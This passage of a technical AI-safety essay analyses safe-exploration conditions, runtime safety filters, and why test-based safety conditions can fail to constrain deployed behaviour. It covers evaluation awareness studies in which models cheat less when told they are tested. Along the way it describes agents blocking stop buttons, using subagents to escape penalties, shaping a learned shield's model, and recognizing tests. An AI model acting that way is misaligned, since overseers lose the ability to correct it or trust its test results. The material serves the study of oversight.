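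The definition above requires the same return policy to work across all the environments the agent considers possible, which is stricter than requiring that some way back exists. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent can move to a place from which the way home leads through either an upper or a lower state. Both are equally likely, and the agent can't tell which is right. If a wrong turn is final, any return policy gets home only half the time. The weaker rule would allow the move because a way back certainly exists, but the definition rejects it for any δ over 0.5.

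Planning with the average of those environments doesn't work either. Suppose a lift out of a valley either always works or never does, with equal probability. In the average environment, each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that tries ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting out. In reality, its chance stays at 50% however often it tries.

Designers also can't just forbid certain states. In another example, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state. One is safe at level 0.8, while the other is certain to end in a state it can never leave. A rule about the shared state would either forbid both policies or permit both.

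Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute, which lowers the estimated chance of getting home wherever the agent is unsure that a move will work. In one test, the chance that a cliff blocked the way back was 20%, and the method used 40%.

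A simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much it had learned about the terrain after 15,000 steps, measured by how much its uncertainty fell.

| Required chance of getting back | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

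The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as the rover did under even the strictest rule in the table. A 98% rule based on the average environment did as badly as no rule.

### Checking each action against a backup

Control engineers usually put the check in a separate module between the controller and the machine, which they call a *safety filter*. In reinforcement learning it is called a *shield*, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment.

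The filter has to look ahead because an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state where disaster is unavoidable, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time.

Designers supply three things in advance: the states they allow, a *backup controller* such as full braking, and a smaller *backup set* of states, such as standing still, in which the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. At each step:

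1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the state this action would lead to.
3. From that state, it simulates the backup controller for a fixed number of steps.
4. If the simulated machine stays within the allowed states and ends in the backup set, the filter lets the action through.
5. Otherwise, the filter discards the action and runs the backup controller.

Suppose a car can speed up or brake by 1 unit of speed per second. It can stop within a distance d only if its speed is at most √(2d). At 8 units from a wall, the limit is 4, so a car moving at 3.9 can still stop. If it accelerated for a tenth of a second, it would be moving at 4.0 with about 7.6 units left, where the limit is 3.9, so the filter makes it brake.

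The filter lets an action through only after confirming that the backup would work from the next state. If it has to reject the next action, it can therefore still run the backup. The machine stays safe as long as the filter's model is accurate and the machine starts in a state where the backup works. This holds for any main controller, whether it is a person, a neural network or a program written to cause a crash.

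In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a filter of this kind, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, as it does in every recovery. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*.

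### Results with learning agents

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, tested a shield that builds its predictive model of the machine from the agent's experience. The shield's designers supply the backup controller and the backup set. The table compares the shielded agent with PPO-Lag, a method that trains an agent to keep violations low on average. It shows results from the end of training for five of the ten simulated tasks.

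| Task | Shielded: safe | Shielded: score | PPO-Lag: safe | PPO-Lag: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 100% | 91.3 | 88% | 73.2 |
| Reach a target under a speed limit | 100% | 23.0 | 0% | 22.9 |
| Reach a target behind an obstacle | 100% | 22.9 | 0% | 34.2 |
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 100% | 30.7 | 81% | 171.0 |
| Hop forward without falling | 100% | 1,000 | 0% | 624 |

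The shielded agent was also safe in the other five tasks. CPO, another method without a shield, did better than PPO-Lag but fell short of 100% safety in eight of the ten tasks. The shielded agent's policy was still unsafe when the researchers ran it without the shield, so the safety came from the shield rather than from anything the agent had learned.

In the hopping task, the shield overrode the agent at every step, leaving the backup controller in charge. As a result, the robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright but none for moving forward. Although the robot stayed upright, the shield guaranteed only a 90% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps, because it accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 at each step.

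The freedom a filter leaves depends on its backup. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a corridor with an obstacle that filled its width and moved at twice the robot's top speed. The backup was to hide in a pocket in the wall. One filter let the robot advance only if it could still reach safety by turning back after the next step. Under this filter, the main controller was in charge for 55.3% of the steps, and the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. A filter called gatekeeper also let the robot advance if switching to the backup at some later moment, up to ten seconds ahead, would be safe. This raised the main controller's share to 87.5%, and the robot got through.

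### What gives the condition force

Moldovan and Abbeel's definition requires only that a good return policy exists, whereas a filter chooses a specific backup and tests it before the machine acts, so nobody has to find one in an emergency. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the backup can even be an unreliable program, because the filter can check each escape route the program generates and keep the last one that passed in case the program fails to find another. The guarantee is weaker if the backup is still being learned. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield that trains its backup policy alongside the agent's main policy and can let unsafe actions through early in training.

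The filter also acts on the result of its check without waiting for a request, whereas an agent that would stop if asked can lock the control room so that nobody can ask. A filter can act by running the backup, but Kim and colleagues describe a third filter that never does. It still overrides the main controller, by replacing an unsafe action with the closest one that keeps the backup available.

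All this works only if the agent can't control the filter. Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and its designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. That is reasonable for pilots, who don't want to crash and might stop trusting a system they couldn't override. But if an AI agent stood to gain from actions the filter blocks, letting it turn the filter off would make the filter useless. Running the filter as separate software may not be enough, either. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a failure in shared power, memory or position estimates can disable a controller and its safeguards together.

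### Where the condition becomes empty

An agent that can always return can still do damage along the way. For the simulated Mars rover, a state was just a location, so it could have crushed anything in its path, or released a second robot that nobody could recall, as long as it could still drive back. If states instead described the whole world, breaking a vase would make the home state unreachable, so the condition would forbid it. But the condition would also forbid breaking an egg to make an omelette, whereas a penalty on lost abilities would allow it if the omelette were worth more than the penalty.

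An agent can also satisfy the condition without ever coming back. Suppose a delivery robot moves to another city and always keeps enough charge to drive home. Its policy is δ-safe even for δ = 1, because a return policy exists that is certain to work. A filter would send the robot home only when its charge was about to fall too low for the trip, which never happens if it can recharge where it is. This doesn't matter for an aircraft, where the filter is meant to prevent a crash, not to make the pilot land. Overseers who want the robot back need a recall that it can't ignore.

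The random recall time leaves another gap in the definition. If the chance of recall at each step is 1%, the chance that recall takes more than 500 steps is about 0.7%. A policy that is certain to drive off a cliff at step 500 therefore counts as more than 99% safe. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm replans after every step, so it would reject that policy as the rover got closer to the cliff, but an agent that committed to its first plan would drive off.

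A filter protects only against the failures its designers specified. Auto GCAS checks for terrain, and avoiding other aircraft requires a separate system with nine maneuvers of its own. Avoiding one danger can also create the other, since a climb away from the ground may lead into another aircraft. The list of failures is much harder to write for an AI that talks to people. *Human-AI Safety* proposes filters for conversation, and gives the example of one that changes an assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The filter can do this only if it counts the accident as a failure and predicts that the user would otherwise cause it. It also needs a safe backup, and silence isn't always safe, for example when a hospital relies on an AI for dosing advice.

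Finally, the check is only as reliable as the filter's model, and the agent may be able to influence that model. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield allowed some violations early in training, before it had learned enough. Because the shield learns from what the agent does, an agent that wanted more freedom could choose its experiences to loosen the shield. For example, a car that practiced braking only on dry roads might lead the shield to predict short stopping distances everywhere, if its model ignored rain. Their agent could not learn to do this, because it improved its policy in short simulated runs that left the shield out, but an agent that planned further ahead and understood the shield might.

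Even a filter that the agent can't alter may have gaps the agent can find. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies filters that judge actions from a compressed version of a camera image. If the compression makes a safe scene and an unsafe one look the same, the filter has to treat them alike. The researchers use known unsafe actions to set the filter's threshold, so that it accepts a new unsafe action with a probability of at most, say, 1%. This limit holds only if the new actions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If an agent searched for unsafe actions that the filter accepts, nearly all the unsafe actions it proposed could get through.

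Learning the model safely is a separate problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) observes that, without further assumptions, any untried action could turn out to be extremely good or disastrous, so an agent can't safely try it but could miss a great deal by avoiding it. The paper's agent can ask a mentor for help, so it relies partly on someone who already knows which mistakes are permanent.

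## When such conditions stop binding, and which designs resist

In the cases of Volkswagen's software, the locked control room and the subagent that waits two turns, the safety condition depends on behavior in one set of situations and the harm happens in another. If an agent can tell the two sets apart, the condition does not limit the harm.

### The general result

A *history* is everything an agent has observed and done up to some moment. Here a policy depends on the whole history instead of only the current state. Let T be the set of histories on which the condition depends, and let A be the set of histories that can occur in actual use. Suppose T and A have no history in common, so the agent can always tell which set its history is in.

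Take any policy σ that satisfies the condition and any other policy ρ, however harmful. Now combine them:

π(h) = σ(h), if h is in T

π(h) = ρ(h), otherwise

In T, π does exactly what σ does, and in A it does exactly what ρ does. The condition depends only on what π does in T, so π satisfies it. Any actual behavior is therefore compatible with satisfying the condition.

The proof also covers some cases where T and A overlap. If ρ never leads the agent into T, then π and ρ still produce the same actual behavior, because they differ only in T. The agent with the locked control room meets its condition this way. Stop requests could have reached it in actual use, but its first action prevented them.

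For example, suppose a robot has two possible histories, one in which its screen shows "drill" and one in which it shows "live." The robot then either stops or works, and the condition is that it stops in drills. Of the four possible policies, this rules out the two that work in drills. One of the remaining policies stops in live runs and the other works, so the condition doesn't restrict what the robot might do in a live run.

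Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a similar result for language models. Passing a finite set of tests shows only that a model belongs to a class of policies that behave alike in those tests and may differ elsewhere. This holds whether the model switches behavior strategically or has just overfitted to the way tests usually look. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised learning to train a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, that complied when the text openly signaled an evaluation and behaved differently when the signal was only implicit.

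These results show that a two-part policy can exist, but whether a given agent has one depends on its goals and training.

### When the histories share a beginning or look alike

Suppose the condition limits the robot's speed in drills to 2 meters per second, and the robot has to choose its speed before the screen lights up. It makes one choice for both drills and live runs, so the limit applies to both. Once the screen lights up, the robot's behavior in live runs is unconstrained again. A counterfactual oracle gives its answer before the erasure event, so the part shared by both cases includes the whole answer but nothing that happens once people read it.

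An agent may also be able to guess which case it is in without being sure. Suppose it does harm in a fraction α of tests. Let d be the largest difference, over all sets of observations, between how often tests and actual use produce them. Then

harm rate in actual use ≤ α + d

To see why, let q(o) be the probability that the agent does harm after observing o. The harm rate in actual use minus the rate in tests is

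Σ [P(o | use) − P(o | test)] · q(o), summed over all observations o

Since q(o) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the agent does harm after exactly those observations that are more common in actual use than in tests, and it then equals d. If α is 1% and d is 5%, the agent does harm in at most 6% of actual cases. If tests and actual use look identical to the agent, d is 0 and the two rates are equal.

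The difference d can be large even when tests and actual use overlap. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that behaves safely except in a context that is rare in tests and common in actual use. If that context makes up one in 100,000 tests and 10% of actual use, then 10,000 tests have only a 9.5% chance of including it, while the model does harm in 10% of actual cases.

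Designers can try to shrink d by making tests more realistic. But *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that the problem lasts as long as a test reveals any information about whether it is a test. The paper doesn't claim that anyone can measure or remove all of that information in practice.

### Five kinds of failure

The cases in the earlier sections fall into five kinds:

- The trigger never occurs, as when the agent locked the control room and no stop request could arrive.
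- The agent, or something it built, recognizes the hypothetical, as when a subagent held back only while the agent followed its default policy.
- Another system acts in the agent's place, as when a subagent pressed the blue button while the agent stood still.
- The agent restricts its own options, as when it gave up the ability to turn so that it could walk past the red button.
- The harm is a side effect that the condition doesn't measure, as when a news feed radicalized users without gaining anything from their new opinions.

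The proof applies most directly when an agent can recognize that it isn't in the hypothetical world. In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong wrote of the subagent that "the constraints are counterfactual, in a world it knows it isn't in."

The proof also shows why an agent gains freedom by building a subagent or restricting itself. Attainable utility depends on what would happen if the agent pursued an auxiliary goal, such as reaching the red button. If we treat the agent and everything it builds as following a single policy, the histories in which the agent heads for the red button belong to T, and those in which it stands still or walks past belong to A. The agent satisfies the condition by arranging its prospects in T, which never happens.

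Side effects are different because there may be no test for the agent to recognize. The news feed's objective applies during actual use but counts only some of the consequences. More realistic or random tests would not fix this unless somebody also measured users' opinions.

The measure can also reward harm. Harms's formula for the power of a principal gave 0.5 to an obedient agent and 50.5 to one that ruined the world, because it subtracts a value that the agent can lower. The compensation for shutdown has a milder version of this flaw. A designer can check for it by listing every subtracted term and asking whether the agent could lower it.

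### Whether current models recognize tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a language model's ability to tell pre-release safety tests from real use. Researchers usually measure it by showing the model conversations and asking whether each came from a test. They score the answers by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

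*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 12 models, using 413 conversations from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

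These scores give a minimum value for d. If the AUROC is a, there is a cutoff that flags a larger share of tests than of real conversations, by at least 1 − √(2(1 − a)). For Opus 4.6, that difference is at least 53 percentage points. The limit α + d is then above 50%, so on conversations like these, the harm rate in tests guarantees very little by itself.

However, the models had been asked whether they were looking at a test, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. They also assume that the models answer honestly. The models' judgments depended partly on the writing style of the model that wrote the conversation. Every model they tested judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by other models.

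Smaller models do worse. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models whose weights anyone can download, and 24 beat chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added about 0.07.

Much of this ability came from recognizing a format. Test questions often look like exam questions, so the researchers also used 5,733 prompts in which both tests and real requests could be either exam-like or casual. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, so both were in effect guessing once the format was no longer a clue.

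A model may also represent the difference between testing and deployment internally without reporting it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For all six, the classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

### Whether they behave differently

Recognition is a safety problem only if models act on it. The most direct experiments keep the task the same and change what the model is told about it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting way to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. Nayan and colleagues used 2,587 matched pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as real and once as hypothetical, and separately added framings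 to 200 harmful requests.

| Model | Behavior | Change to the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheated | Told it is in a benchmark | 34% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Cheated | Told it is in a benchmark | 57% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Refused outright | Task called hypothetical instead of real | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| 35 open models | Complied with harmful request | Told a grader will assess the reply | 18.0% | 13.2% |
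| 35 open models | Complied with harmful request | Told the situation is real | 18.0% | 12.2% |

The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from one environment and a few days of work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The earlier version showed little change. The DeepSeek model refused less often when the task was hypothetical, but it mostly gave ambiguous answers instead and still complied about 11% of the time.

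Mentioning a grader made the open models more cautious, but so did telling them that the situation was real. The last two rows are therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply behave better when somebody is testing them. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect. Nayan and colleagues also compared their measures of awareness, behavior and control with one another. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant, a strong one between how well a model recognized tests and how far it resisted changes in framing. Because the other measures varied mostly independently, the researchers conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safely a model will behave in real use.

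Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator used interpretability tools to review each transcript. The investigator found internal activity linking awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much those choices changed or in which direction.

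Researchers can estimate the direction by suppressing the relevant internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed some of the features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model was less likely to mention being tested and misbehaved more, as one would expect if awareness had been improving its behavior in tests.

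Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* found an effect in the same direction in a more realistic setting. Researchers gave models conflicting goals and placed opportunities for sabotage in four production codebases. Models that recognized the test usually avoided sabotage, but some committed it anyway.

Awareness of being tested can also make behavior worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply with harmful requests more readily if it thinks nothing real is at stake. The effect also depends on what the model thinks is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when, in its reasoning, it treated a request as a test of its abilities rather than its safety. Tests can therefore overestimate harm as well as underestimate it.

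What models write about being tested is weak evidence of whether they think they are being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 didn't often express a conviction that it was in a safety evaluation. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested. But in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to behave differently in tests, and the models still did so when their reasoning no longer mentioned a test.

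*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. These studies show that leading models can often recognize tests and that some change their behavior when they do, but they don't yet give a reliable estimate of how much worse any model behaves in real use than in tests.

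### Choosing tests after the agent has committed itself

If a random draw picks the test cases after the agent has acted, T and A are identical up to the draw, so the agent can't tell them apart when it acts. For a language model, developers could grade a random sample of its real outputs in addition to running artificial tests. This works only if the agent can't predict or influence the draw and the graders can recognize a bad output.

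Grading also comes too late to prevent some harm, such as the deletion of a database. The threat of a penalty might deter the agent, but the penalty would have to be large. If people check 1% of actions, and a bad action gains the agent 1 when nobody checks it, the penalty must exceed 99. No penalty is large enough to deter a disaster that puts the agent in control of its own penalties.

The main drawbacks are the graders' time and the delay if an output has to wait for the draw. A less demanding substitute is to have the model being tested rewrite the latest messages in real conversations. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't fully disguise the test data. After models had rewritten nine messages, their judgments still depended on which model had written the original conversation.

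Developers with access to a model's internals can instead try to make the model treat a test as real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave in tests as it did with real users. It is hard to know whether this has worked for a model whose real behavior nobody has seen.

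### Simulating what the agent will really do

If the rollout uses the agent's actual policy, the simulated behavior is the same as the real behavior, so there is no gap between T and A for a subagent to detect.

The method requires an accurate model of the agent, everything it builds and how people respond. If the model has a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly, and errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of predicting 100 steps in a row correctly. Simulating the actual policy also takes more computation than simulating inaction.

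The remedy doesn't help if the quantity measured in the simulation is itself hypothetical, as with the powerful copy that promised to obey orders its original never gave.

### Measuring outcomes whoever causes them

An agent can't escape the penalty by using a subagent or restricting its own abilities if the penalty uses a measure that covers all agents, such as the number of broken vases, and the baseline is a world where the agent never acted.

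The designer still has to choose quantities that cover the possible harms, and to predict what would have happened without the agent. The measure also penalizes the agent for what other people do in response to it. If a delivery robot frees up an afternoon for its owner, who then drops a vase, the damage counts against the robot. This kind of baseline also restores the agent's incentive to undo good work.

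Counting outcomes doesn't limit power that nobody has used yet. For example, a subagent at the controls of a dam could cause a flood, but there is no outcome to count until it does. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power addresses part of this problem, but it includes abilities that people never use, so it replaces the original hypothetical with one about what people could do.

### Sometimes carrying out the hypothetical

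Overseers can turn some hypothetical events into real ones. With the locked control room, they could hold an unannounced drill each morning with probability one in seven, and count a drill that doesn't get through as a failure. If they need to stop the agent on 1% of mornings, they would find the lock before they needed the button about 93% of the time. Without drills, they would find it on the first morning they needed to stop the agent.

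Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, show that a safety rule can appear unnecessary when no test triggers it. They studied AI agents that control devices such as home cameras, using written instructions that contain both practical tips and safety rules. For example, an agent may stream video from a living room only if the affected residents consent. An automatic procedure deleted every instruction the agents didn't need to complete a set of authorized tasks. Everybody had consented in those tasks, so the consent rule made no difference to completing them. The procedure deleted about 95% to 98% of the instructions, and the agents still completed the tasks used to choose the deletions.

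The researchers then repeated the requests with a single fact changed, such as whether a resident had consented. The table shows the combined results for four models.

| Safety rules | Unauthorized actions in 432 trials |
|---|---|
| Full original instructions | 38 |
| After the deletions | 265 |
| Rules put back into the instructions | 29 |
| Separate software checks the rules before each action | 0 |

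The software check stopped every unauthorized action in these trials, but one of the four models then completed too few authorized tasks to pass. Even the full instructions didn't prevent all violations, so the researchers require zero unauthorized actions rather than a result no worse than before.

A drill like this tests the trigger, but a capable model might recognize that it is a drill. Drills are therefore most useful when they look exactly like real requests until the agent has responded. They also interrupt real work, and some hypotheticals are too dangerous to carry out, such as giving an agent control of a power grid to see how it behaves.

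Hudson's random refusals have the narrower purpose of improving the agent's predictions. They don't stop the agent from blocking a request when it loses nothing by doing so.

### Limiting what training selects for

The proof shows that harmful policies can satisfy a condition. Limits on training don't change this, but they are meant to make training less likely to find those policies. For example, consequence-invariant training doesn't directly favor a predictor that behaves well in tests to achieve something later.

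The bound that Bengio and colleagues proved is useful only if dangerous predictors are rare. The method also excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a system for bringing about particular future states, which is how developers train many agents. Any planning has to come from the software around the predictor, and that software needs its own safeguards.

Limits on training can conflict with testing in actual use. Suppose developers deploy a predictor, discard it when something goes wrong, and keep training new ones until one causes no visible trouble. They are selecting predictors for their consequences, which the method forbids. If one predictor in 1,000 is harmful but able to hide it, and 90% of the rest cause visible trouble, these hidden ones make up about 1% of the predictors that survive. Developers can still shut down a harmful predictor, but they have to account for this selection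 when they interpret its replacement's clean record.

### The cases compared

The remedies in the table are partial. When a case has more than one weakness, the table lists the weakness that most directly stops the condition from binding.

| Hypothetical used | Route to vacuity | Best available remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the oracle's answer | The score leaves out what the answer does to readers | Allow only answers from a list believed to be safe |
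| The predictor withholds its answer | A constant predictor gives silence and answering the same risk | Train on safety questions, and withhold some low-stakes answers at random |
| The agent carries on despite the button | The agent blocks the button for a small gain | Require a remote signal to continue, and hold drills |
| The agent refuses correction | Blocking the request costs nothing | Use several channels, and send an update when one is disrupted |
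| People's opinions develop without the system's influence | Opinions change as a side effect | Measure the change directly, against people who didn't use the system |
| The agent skips its last action | A subagent acts while the agent does nothing | Measure outcomes whoever causes them, against a world where the agent never acted |
| The agent follows a default policy from now on | A subagent sees that the agent isn't following it | Simulate the agent's actual policy |
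| The agent pursues an auxiliary goal | The agent restricts its own ability to pursue it | Measure outcomes, though this leaves out unused power |
| The principal has other values | None, because the formula rewards harm | Discard the formula |
| People pursue any of many goals | The AI gets credit for abilities that nobody uses | Give more weight to goals people are likely to have, and test important controls |
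| The agent returns to safety | The agent never has to return | Recall it at random times |
| The model is in a safety test | The model recognizes the test | Grade real outputs chosen at random afterward |
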